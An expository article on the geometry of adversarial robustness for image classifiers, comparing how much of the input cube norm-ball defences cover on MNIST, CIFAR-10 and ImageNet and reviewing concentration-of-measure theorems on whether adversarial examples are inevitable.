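# Norm balls in high dimensions: how much of the input space adversarial defences cover

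## Norm balls, the input cube and the defended region

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier (a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list) now labels it as something else. In most defences, researchers take a set of known inputs and draw a small region, called a norm ball, around each one. They then either train the model to keep the right label throughout the ball or prove that its label cannot change there.

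A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which image files usually store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing each value by 255 makes the image a point in [0,1]^784. In general, an input of d numbers scaled this way is a point in the input cube [0,1]^d, where d is the ambient dimension. The cube contains every possible image with d values. Nearly all of them look like static, but a classifier still assigns each one a label.

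The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces research on adversarial examples to two independent discoveries. Battista Biggio, a co-author of the tutorial, and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter inputs to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Random noise of the same size rarely causes an error, so an attacker has to search for an alteration that does, but the search takes little computation.

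*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation based on the number of coordinates, d. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of the weights. No pixel moves by more than ε, but the effect grows in proportion to d as long as the weights keep their size. The same method works on neural networks, with the gradient of the model's loss in place of the weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the images altered this way with ε = 0.25.

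### Three shapes of ball

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The norm ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all points x' with ‖x' − x‖_p ≤ ε, where p specifies the norm.

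With two pixels, the balls can be drawn in the plane. For an image at (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the l_infinity ball is a square that runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions. The l_2 ball is a disc of radius 0.1 inside that square, and the l_1 ball is a diamond inside the disc, with its four corners where the disc touches the square. The point (0.58, 0.58) lies only in the square, while (0.56, 0.56) lies in both the square and the disc but outside the diamond.

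The three norm balls differ more in high dimensions than they appear to on paper. In d dimensions, the l_infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, and its corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre. For 784 pixels, that is 28 times the radius of the l_2 ball with the same ε. Robustness in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) discusses a well-known MNIST classifier trained against l_infinity changes. Its accuracy fell to 35% under l_2 attacks, and to zero when attackers could change a few pixels by any amount.

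Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that most proofs of robustness concern l_infinity balls. An 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified this norm by reasoning that a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. The radii used on MNIST are far larger than 1/255.

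### What training optimises and what a certificate proves

Adversarial training is the standard defence that comes without a proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as one problem nested inside another. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a model with parameters θ does badly on input x with true label y. Training then looks for

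min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, usually a norm ball. The inner step hunts for the worst point in the ball around x, and the outer step adjusts the model to do better at that point. For the hunt they start somewhere in the ball, take repeated steps that raise the loss, and pull the point back whenever it leaves the ball. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

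Searching for the worst point in each ball during training lowers the error rate much more than sampling points at random. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of this method to cut the 89.4% error rate mentioned above to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise instead, adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%. Both kinds of training use points from the same balls, but random noise misses nearly all the points that cause the errors.

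Adversarial training searches the ball for the input with the highest loss, but the search can miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times from random points in a ball and reached very similar losses each time, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) explains that adversarial training in effect underestimates the worst-case loss, while *certified training* overestimates it, and this overestimate makes a guarantee possible.

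Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at x if every point within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. A certificate for x is a radius for which this has been proved. One way to get a certificate is to build a model whose scores are limited in how fast they can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r in the l_2 norm moves the list of class scores by at most r, and that for some image the top class scores 0.9 and the runner-up 0.2. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap of 0.7 lowers the top score by 0.35 and raises the runner-up by 0.35, which is a move of 0.35·√2, or about 0.49. So no point within 0.49 of the image can get a different label, and that ball is a certified region. Other methods include randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.

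The certificate proves only that the label stays the same throughout the ball, even if that label is wrong. The usual score for a defence, robust accuracy, therefore counts the test images that the model still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a fixed ball. This can overestimate how many images are robust, because a stronger attack might succeed on more of them. Counting only correctly labelled images that have a certificate can underestimate the number, because a proof can fail even where the label is constant.

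Training and certification still deal with balls around particular inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual contest for proof tools. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The paper's example is one MNIST classifier with one image and one value of ε.

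### Which inputs, and how large a ball?

Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out two limits of such guarantees in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017). First, nobody can list all the inputs around which to place a ball, because nobody can foresee every naturally occurring image. Second, the balls only approximate the regions that people care about. Researchers keep them small because everyone agrees that all points in a small enough ball should have the same label, but the full region around a photograph that shares its label is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that no norm describes. Verification would first require a definition of the "legal inputs", meaning all those the model should classify correctly, and a test set usually contains only a small part of them.

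Eight years later Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen described the same difficulty. Designers would like to know about every relevant ball, but the relevant balls have no formal definition, so designers check the balls around a test set and hope that the rest are similar. Tools that try to cover all inputs at once are limited to smaller networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also measured the distances between MNIST test images. The closest pair differ by 0.33 in the l_infinity norm, so even a ball of radius 0.3 around a test image, which is large by the field's standards, contains no other test image.

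Goodfellow and Papernot called small balls conservative, but that claim needs qualifying on MNIST. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits within l_infinity balls and asked people what they saw. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. Alterations made by hand succeeded 26% of the time at radius 0.3 and 88% of the time at radius 0.4. One model provably gave 87% of test images their original label throughout a ball of radius 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images. The proof was correct, but the balls contained pictures of other digits.

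A ball can therefore stop short of the true region in one direction and extend past it in another. Tramèr and colleagues show that this is hard to fix, because constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. MNIST may be an unusually bad case, since it was then the only image dataset on which anyone had made models robust in balls of that size.

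### Manifolds and tubes

If almost every point in the input cube is an image of static, the cube's volume may not matter. A photograph of a cup can change in only a limited number of independent ways, such as when the camera moves or the light shifts. If there are k such ways, the photographs form a k-dimensional surface inside the cube. This surface is called a data manifold, k is its intrinsic dimension, and d − k is its codimension. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data lie on or near surfaces with k much smaller than d.

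A wire curving through a three-dimensional room is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number, the distance along the wire, fixes a point on it. Its codimension is two. An ideal wire, with no thickness, has no volume. The wire and a layer of insulation of thickness ε around it together form a tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold. The tube is three-dimensional, like the room.

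Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the attacker start from any point on the data manifold and move by up to ε, so a safe classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. A training set supplies only some points on the manifold, and the ε-balls around them may leave parts of that region uncovered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider high codimension, meaning many independent directions leading off the manifold, a key source of adversarial examples. A wire in a room has two such directions, while a 784-pixel image that varied in 20 ways would have 764.

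### Two meanings of "concentration"

Arguments about robustness in high dimensions use two geometric facts that are easy to confuse, partly because they share a word.

A cube with sides half as long as those of the input cube fills 0.5^d of it, which for d = 100 is less than one part in 10^30. Concentration of measure, by contrast, is about sets that already hold a substantial share of the probability, say half. In many high-dimensional spaces, expanding any such set to include every point within a short distance of it makes it hold almost all the probability. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives a bound for images whose pixels take independent, evenly spread values. For images with 784 pixels, the bound implies that all but about 0.025% of images are within 84 pixel changes of any given half of them.

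This matters for robustness because expanding the set of a model's errors produces a set that contains every input an attacker can push into an error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the effect as a warning but does not conclude that robustness on real images is impossible.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) calls a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. This term is easily confused with concentration of measure, which has almost the opposite implication for robustness. The discouraging theorems from concentration of measure have force when the data are spread fairly evenly, but a class packed into a tiny volume can escape them. The same three researchers' 2024 paper renamed the property "localized", a better term,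 to avoid the confusion.

One distribution can have both properties. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length a, smaller than 1, in a corner of the input cube. The data are localised because they occupy only a^d of the volume, a fraction that shrinks as d grows. The same bound on pixel changes holds for every value of a.

### Coverage of what?

The defended region is the union of all the balls. Its coverage is its volume divided by the volume of some larger set, and depends heavily on the set chosen. The defended region fills a minute share of the input cube, but most of the rest of the cube is static that nobody needs a model to label. Low coverage of the tube would be more troubling, because every point in the tube lies within ε of a possible real input.

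Even then, low coverage does not necessarily make a classifier vulnerable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that adversarial examples will remain, and will probably be easy to find, "if the method behaves arbitrarily outside" the balls. They name the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, as a method that doesn't. Suppose two straight wires run through the room, parallel and a metre apart, one for each class, with a training example every ten centimetres along both. Balls with a radius of one centimetre around the examples fill about 13% of a tube of the same radius around each wire. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right throughout both tubes, and everywhere else within 49 centimetres of either wire. A classifier that was right only inside the balls could be wrong in the other 87% of each tube. Where a trained neural network falls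 between those two cases has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the volumes alone.

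## MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: the share of the cube that defended balls fill

The input cube has sides of length 1, so its volume is 1 in any number of dimensions, and the volume of a region inside it equals the share of the cube it fills. An l_infinity ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume in d dimensions is (2ε)^d.

An MNIST image has 784 values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Classifiers usually receive ImageNet photographs as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A common radius on MNIST is 0.3. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

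Numbers this small are easiest to calculate with base-10 logarithms. On MNIST, 2ε is 0.6, which has the logarithm −0.2218. Multiplying by the 784 dimensions gives −173.9, so one ball fills about 10^-174 of the cube. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is 16/255, with the logarithm −1.2024, and multiplying by 3,072 dimensions gives −3693.8, or about 10^-3694 of the cube. On ImageNet, 2ε is 8/255, with the logarithm −1.50345, and multiplying by 150,528 dimensions gives −226,311, or about 10^-226311 of the cube.

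A defence has a ball for every training image. ImageNet's usual training set has 1,281,167 images, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Multiplying one ball's volume by that number adds 6.1 to an exponent of −226,311. Any overlap between the balls reduces their total volume, so the last column of the table is an upper limit.

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | Radius ε | Share filled by one ball | Training images | Share filled by all the balls |
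| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 10^-174 | 60,000 | 10^-169 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 10^-3694 | 50,000 | 10^-3689 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 10^-226,311 | 1,281,167 | 10^-226,305 |

Image files store whole numbers, so the cube contains a finite number of possible images, and the ball's share can also be found by counting them. A CIFAR-10 image can take 256^3072 forms, or about 10^7398. A ball of radius 8/255 leaves 17 choices for each value that isn't near 0 or 255, so it contains up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Its share is then at most about 10^-3618, compared with 10^-3694 by volume. The share is tiny either way, but the ball still contains far too many images for anyone to check one by one.

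### Why l_2 and l_1 balls are smaller still

Under the l_infinity norm, each pixel can change by up to the full radius, however much the others change. Under the l_1 and l_2 norms, all the pixels share a single perturbation budget, which puts a factorial in the denominator of the ball's volume.

For l_1, consider only the changes that raise every value, so that the d increases are positive and sum to at most r. Replace the list of increases with its running totals: the first increase, the first plus the second, and so on. This step preserves volume, and it produces every list of d numbers between 0 and r that is in ascending order. If someone picked d numbers between 0 and r at random, all d! orderings would be equally likely, so ascending lists make up 1/d! of the cube [0,r]^d. The increases therefore occupy a volume of r^d/d!. Each value could also have gone down instead of up, which gives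 2^d regions of the same size and a total of

(2r)^d / d!.

The l_2 ball has the volume

π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where, for even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of d/2. An equivalent rule shows where the shrinking comes from: going from d − 2 dimensions to d multiplies the volume by 2πr²/d. With r = 0.5 this factor is 0.39 at d = 4 and 0.0005 at d = 3,072. A larger radius only delays the decline, because d eventually exceeds 2πr² whatever r is. As Mucsányi and colleagues put it, the denominator grows much faster than the numerator and drives the volume to zero.

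Croce and colleagues set the l_2 radius for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. In the volume formula, π^1536 adds 763.6 to the base-10 exponent, 0.5^3072 subtracts 924.8, and dividing by 1536! subtracts another 4229.2, so the ball fills about 10^-4390 of the cube. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an l_1 radius of 12 on the same dataset, and that ball fills 24^3072/3072! of the cube, or about 10^-5141.

The volumes are easier to compare as the side of a cube with the same volume, which is 0.063 for the l_infinity ball, 0.037 for the l_2 ball and 0.021 for the l_1 ball. Yet the l_2 ball allows a single value to move by 0.5, sixteen times as far as the l_infinity ball does, and the l_1 ball allows a dozen values to go from 0 to 1. The ball with the least volume therefore permits the largest change to any one pixel, so volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

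### Balls at the edge of the cube

All these figures are too high, because part of a ball may lie outside the input cube, where there are no images. A value of exactly 0 can only increase and a value of exactly 1 can only decrease, so each such value has a range of ε instead of 2ε and halves the volume. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so most of their pixels are at or near 0. For a digit with 600 fully black pixels, removing the part of the ball outside the cube divides the volume by 2^600, and the ball's share falls from 10^-174 to about 10^-355.

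Croce and Hein showed that clipping the ball to the cube also affects attacks. The effect is largest under l_1, where the budget of 12 is far more than any single value can change. Without the cube's bounds, the best single step would use the whole budget on the most sensitive value, but inside the cube the attacker has to spread it over many values, typically more than 24. Earlier l_1 attacks accounted for these bounds only approximately, so they never reached some parts of the clipped ball. When Croce and Hein searched all of it, they found that earlier work had overestimated l_1 robustness. They expect the worst inputs to lie mostly on the clipped ball's low-dimensional faces, which have zero volume.

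### How large, or how many, would the balls have to be?

Suppose that N balls fill the cube without overlapping. Then N·(2ε)^d = 1, and the radius is

ε = ½ · N^(−1/d).

For 50,000 balls in 3,072 dimensions, N^(−1/d) is 0.9965 and ε is about 0.498. At a radius of 0.5, one ball around a uniformly mid-grey image covers the whole cube. Using 50,000 balls instead of one therefore reduces the required radius by less than 0.002.

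Even that is optimistic, since cubes with sides of 0.9965 cannot fit side by side in a cube with sides of 1. The corners of the input cube are the images in which every value is either 0 or 1. Any two corners differ by 1 in at least one value, so a ball with a radius below 0.5 can contain only one of them. Each of the 2^3072 corners (about 10^925) therefore needs its own ball, even at a radius of 0.499.

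At the usual radius of 8/255, covering the cube takes 16 balls along each axis, or 16^3072 (about 10^3699) in total. No arrangement can use fewer, because the 16^3072 images that use only 16 brightness levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, are too far apart for any two to share a ball.

A theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives almost the same number. If some classifier is robust on data in [0,1]^d at an l_infinity radius of δ, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, with 1/δ rounded up, are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, on average over training sets. The theorem uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is safe at a test image if some training image lies within δ of it. To guarantee 8/255 in this way, δ must be 16/255, which gives a bound of about 4 × 10^3700 examples. For l_2 the number may grow like d^(d/2), as the factorial in the volume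 formula does. The paper also proves that in certain settings any method needs exponentially many examples.

How much of this carries over to photographs depends on where in the cube they lie. One can prove the l_infinity bound by dividing the cube into boxes with sides of at most δ and bounding the chance that a test image falls in a box with no training image. With K boxes and n training images, that chance is at most K/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, so n = 37K brings it just under 1%. Boxes that never receive data don't count towards K, so if photographs occupied only a million of the 10^3699 boxes, 37 million examples would be enough. The exponential number comes from allowing the data to lie anywhere in the cube. Under the manifold hypothesis, photographs are confined to a small part of it, although training balls may also cover very little of a tube around a data manifold.

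### Small changes in radius, enormous changes in volume

Doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2^d in any norm. On CIFAR-10 the factor is 2^3072, or about 10^925, so going from 8/255 to 16/255 raises one l_infinity ball's share from 10^-3694 to 10^-2769. Shrinking the radius by just 1% leaves 0.99^3072 of the volume, or about 4 × 10^-14. Nearly all of a ball's volume therefore lies in a thin layer under its surface.

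Coverage of the cube is useless for comparing defences. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at 9/255 covers 10^157 times the volume of a certificate at 8/255, but in practice it is only slightly better. Mucsányi and colleagues write that the exact value of ε doesn't matter much as long as people can hardly see the changes, but that it is important for everybody to use the same one. A volume is best reported with its dimension and radius, because it contains little information beyond them.

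### From volume to errors

The bound on the share of the cube that defended balls fill is a theorem about volume and does not involve a classifier. Suppose the task is to say whether an image's average value is above 0.5. A classifier that computes the average and compares it with 0.5 is right at every point of the cube, but balls of radius 8/255 around 50,000 training images would still fill at most 10^-3689 of it. For trained networks, the assumption that a model errs wherever nobody has defended it is at least partly false, since adversarially trained networks resist attacks around many test images they never saw in training.

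It is also wrong to infer that a network is safe because its errors fill a small volume. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair, their attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, with each change up to twice as long (in the l_2 norm) as the attack's. Only 0.17% of the images had at least one random change that fooled the network. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94% of the images with one standard network, and random changes up to ten times as long fooled it on 2.5% of those.

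They also prove that if the boundary between two labels is flat near the image, the share of a ball that lies beyond it shrinks exponentially with the dimension, which is why sampling does so badly. With 3,072 values and random changes of up to twice the distance to the boundary, a single try succeeds with a probability below 10^-192. At ten times the attack's length, however, random changes fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 41% of the vulnerable test images, where a flat boundary would allow about 0.003%. Either the boundaries bend around the images or the attack missed some shorter routes across them. Even so, an attacker with access to the gradient can easily find errors that occupy almost none of the ball. Volume therefore measures the risk from inputs drawn evenly at random, but not the risk from an attacker.

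The argument's other weak point is that it compares the balls with the whole cube, almost all of which is static. Consider images of CIFAR-10's size in which every value differs by at most 0.2 from the same colour's value in the pixel to its left. Once the left-hand value is fixed, the next has a range of at most 0.4. An image contains 2,976 such pairs, so these images fill at most 0.4^2976 of the cube, or about 10^-1184. Photographs also have sharp edges, but even if up to a tenth of the pairs can differ by any amount, the share is still below 10^-645. The remaining images would look like noise to a person, and most users lose nothing they want if a defence ignores them.

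Some of the images outside the balls are recognisable pictures, though, rather than static. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture by one pixel hardly changes it for a person, but for most images the shift is large in any l_p norm. The shifted picture therefore lies outside the ball, and users still want the right label for it. The volume count does not separate such pictures from static.

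### Attackers who can submit anything

Attackers can use static even if defenders don't care about it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept the highest-scoring images for each class. Within 50 generations, this produced images that people saw as noise but an MNIST network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. The same procedure was less successful on ImageNet, where median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. A second procedure that favoured regular patterns reached a median of 88.11%, and its images were also mostly unrecognisable.

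Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this on MNIST by adding a class for such images and retraining repeatedly. Each new network learned to reject the old images, but each time they could evolve a new batch that fooled it. The volume count helps explain why, since a few thousand examples of noise cover no more of the cube than a few thousand digits do.

Following the gradient from a noise image gives similar results. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) proposes a sensible standard for this test, which is that either a robust model should have low confidence in the result or the result should resemble a real example of the class. The models tested there often met neither condition, and most networks still failed in later work. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) drew noise uniformly from the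 cube and adjusted it until a network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. Most results still looked like noise, even for many adversarially trained networks, and only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals.

Whether this matters depends on which inputs the attacker is free to submit. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by this freedom, and each class implies measuring coverage as a share of a different set of inputs.

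| What the attacker may submit | Example in Gilmer and colleagues | Matching denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None that they found convincing | All inputs that look identical to a possible real one |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | All watchable versions of the match |
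| Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past both guards and face recognition | All realistic images |
| Anything that carries a given content | Spam in the form of an image | All images that deliver the advertisement |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | The whole cube |

The usual test of a defence, with a random test image and a small norm ball, comes closest to the top row. For this test, the share should be measured against something like a tube around the real images, rather than the whole cube. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable in this way, but could not find a good example. The pirate can crop the boxing match or film it off a television screen because the viewers are cooperating with him, and the spammer doesn't start from an existing image.

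*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown et al., 2018) describes a contest with a rule between these extremes. Attackers may submit any image whose content is unambiguous, and they win if the model is confidently wrong. A rotated or redrawn picture qualifies, however far it is from any training image, but static doesn't, because it has no correct label. Under this rule, the share that defended balls fill should be measured against the volume of all unambiguous images, which nobody knows.

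For the stolen phone, the whole cube is the right denominator. Noise has a correct label here, "not the owner", and the phone must give that label nearly everywhere. The thief must show something to a camera, which rules out many inputs, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate restriction. If a service accepts uploaded files, an attacker can choose every value. In cases like these, a guarantee that covers only small balls around known photographs leaves out almost everything the attacker could send.

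Even so, the share of the cube inside the balls doesn't measure how exposed the phone is. A phone with the same tiny balls around the same photographs could reject every image outside a small region around its owner's face, and it would classify almost the whole cube correctly. A phone that accepted one image in 10^1000 would also classify almost the whole cube correctly, but a thief who could find one of those images by following a gradient would get in.

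## Data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube: why small perturbations reach most points

Even if a model misclassifies only a tiny fraction of the input space, almost every input can be within a small perturbation of an error. When the data are spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, geometry limits how far most inputs can be from an error, whatever the model. The proofs use concentration of measure, not the volume of norm balls. In 2018, several groups used them to argue that adversarial examples might be unavoidable. The proofs are sound, so the dispute is about whether real images are spread out in the way they assume.

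### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the other half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The model has to identify which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer, and changing that answer requires moving the point by at least 0.15.

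An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without an error. The attack on each random point used the same kind of search as adversarial training, but pulled the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so every point along the way was a possible input with the same correct label. On the inner sphere, the attack found an error at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

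The attack never left the data manifold, so these errors cannot be explained by a model having seen no data off the manifold, which was a common explanation for adversarial examples at the time. The inner sphere is an unusual manifold, however, with an intrinsic dimension of 499 and a codimension of only 1. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the trained networks, and with exactly 100, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

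A simpler network makes it easier to see where such rare errors come from. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after some algebra its calculation reduces to

α_1·z_1² + α_2·z_2² + … + α_500·z_500²,

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the α's are learned numbers. If the sum is above 1, the network answers "outer sphere". On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the α's. The network is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples it made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10^-11 or less, yet well over half of the α's were outside that range. A random point gives all 500 α's roughly equal weight, so the mistakes cancel out. An attacker instead moves the point until most of the weight is on α's that are too large.

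With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct values. But when Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect set of values and continued training, the attack found errors again after 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which can keep falling while the worst loss on the sphere rises.

### Why a cap is the best place for errors

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. Those errors are as far as possible from a random point when they form a cap, meaning all the points beyond a certain height in one direction, like the area around the North Pole. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the smallest boundary or expands the least. On a sphere, that shape is a cap. Splitting the cap into scattered pieces would create more boundary, so a step of the same length from the errors would reach more of the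 sphere.

On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends 11 degrees from the pole, so most of the surface is far from it. In 500 dimensions, such a cap extends 84 degrees, to within six degrees of the equator. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 for d = 500. A random point's height in any chosen direction roughly follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, and a cap must extend down to a height of 0.104 (2.33 standard deviations) to include 1% of them.

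A random point's average distance from the cap is about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where μ is the error rate and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. No model with the same error rate can do noticeably better, since no other shape beats a cap. For an error rate of 1% the limit is 0.104. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared real networks with this limit by training 60 of them, using three designs and five sizes of training set, and measuring error rates and distances at several stages of training. All were close to the limit, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this dataset, a model that makes errors can increase the distance to them only by making far fewer. The limit does not apply to a model with no errors, such as the rule with the 1.15 threshold.

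*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result from spheres to any distribution with concentration of measure. An attacker can succeed on every point in the expansion of the error set, so the success rate is at least the smallest probability that the expansion of any equally probable set can have. This bound follows almost directly from the definitions, and the difficult part is proving how small that probability can be.

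Such a step could exist but be too hard to find. For data with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find one in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of coordinates.

### A theorem for the input cube

Images lie in a cube, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for the cube in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. The result depends on how tightly each class is packed, measured by U_c, the highest density that class c reaches anywhere. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, so U_c = 1. A class spread evenly over half the cube has density 2 in that half and 0 elsewhere, so U_c = 2.

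Take any classifier, and any class c to which it assigns at most half of the cube. (At most one class can have more than half.) Draw a random input from class c. With a probability of at least

1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

either the classifier already mislabels this input or some change with an l_2 size of at most ε gives it a different label. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which makes the bound look stronger than it is. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that this is a misprint and that the original proof gives −πε².

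The proof takes the set of points that the classifier does not label c, which fills at least half of the cube, and expands it by ε. An input from class c is safe only if it lies outside the expanded set, so the proof must show that this set covers almost all of the cube.

For data drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, where each coordinate independently follows a bell curve, mathematicians worked out in the 1970s how little a set can grow when it is expanded to include every point within distance ε. A set with probability Φ(a) grows to probability at least Φ(a + ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows to exactly this minimum.

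Shafahi and colleagues extend this to the cube by applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian point, which gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore captures at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set by √(2π)·ε in the Gaussian space. Any set that fills half the cube grows to a volume of at least Φ(√(2π)·ε), which leaves a volume below exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since class c has a density of at most U_c, the share of the class in this remaining safe region is at most U_c times the region's volume.

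For a class spread evenly over the cube, U_c is 1, and at least 99.3% of inputs are either already mislabelled or can be made so by a change of size at most ε = 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are typically 22.6 apart. A change of size 1, spread equally over all the values, moves each by less than five of the 255 brightness levels. The bound doesn't depend on d, but the cube's diagonal is √d, so the same change shrinks relative to the cube as d grows. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound for attackers who may change only a few values, but by any amount.

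Unlike the theorem about spheres, this one applies even to a perfect classifier, but only because it defines adversarial examples differently. For the classifier that compares an image's average value with 0.5, a tiny change can flip the label of nearly every image of evenly spread noise, and the new label is always correct. Shafahi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example, whereas Gilmer and colleagues count only errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the definitions nearly agree when a model is accurate and small changes don't alter the true label. In the average-value example, small changes do alter the true label, so a classifier that ignored them would be wrong.

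### One step, two halves of the cube

The cube theorem is much weaker for l_infinity changes, as this example illustrates. In a cube of uniform noise images with 3,072 values each, half the images have a mean brightness below 0.5, and half have a first value below 0.5. Each of these two sets is then expanded by an l_infinity step of 8/255.

The sum of the 3,072 values averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 16. Lowering each value by 8/255 lowers the sum by 96, or six standard deviations. Values near 0 cannot fall that far, but this reduces the drop by less than 2. All but about one in a billion images can therefore reach the darker half. In the other case, only the first value matters. It can fall by 8/255, or 0.031, so the volume of the half-cube grows from 0.5 to 0.531.

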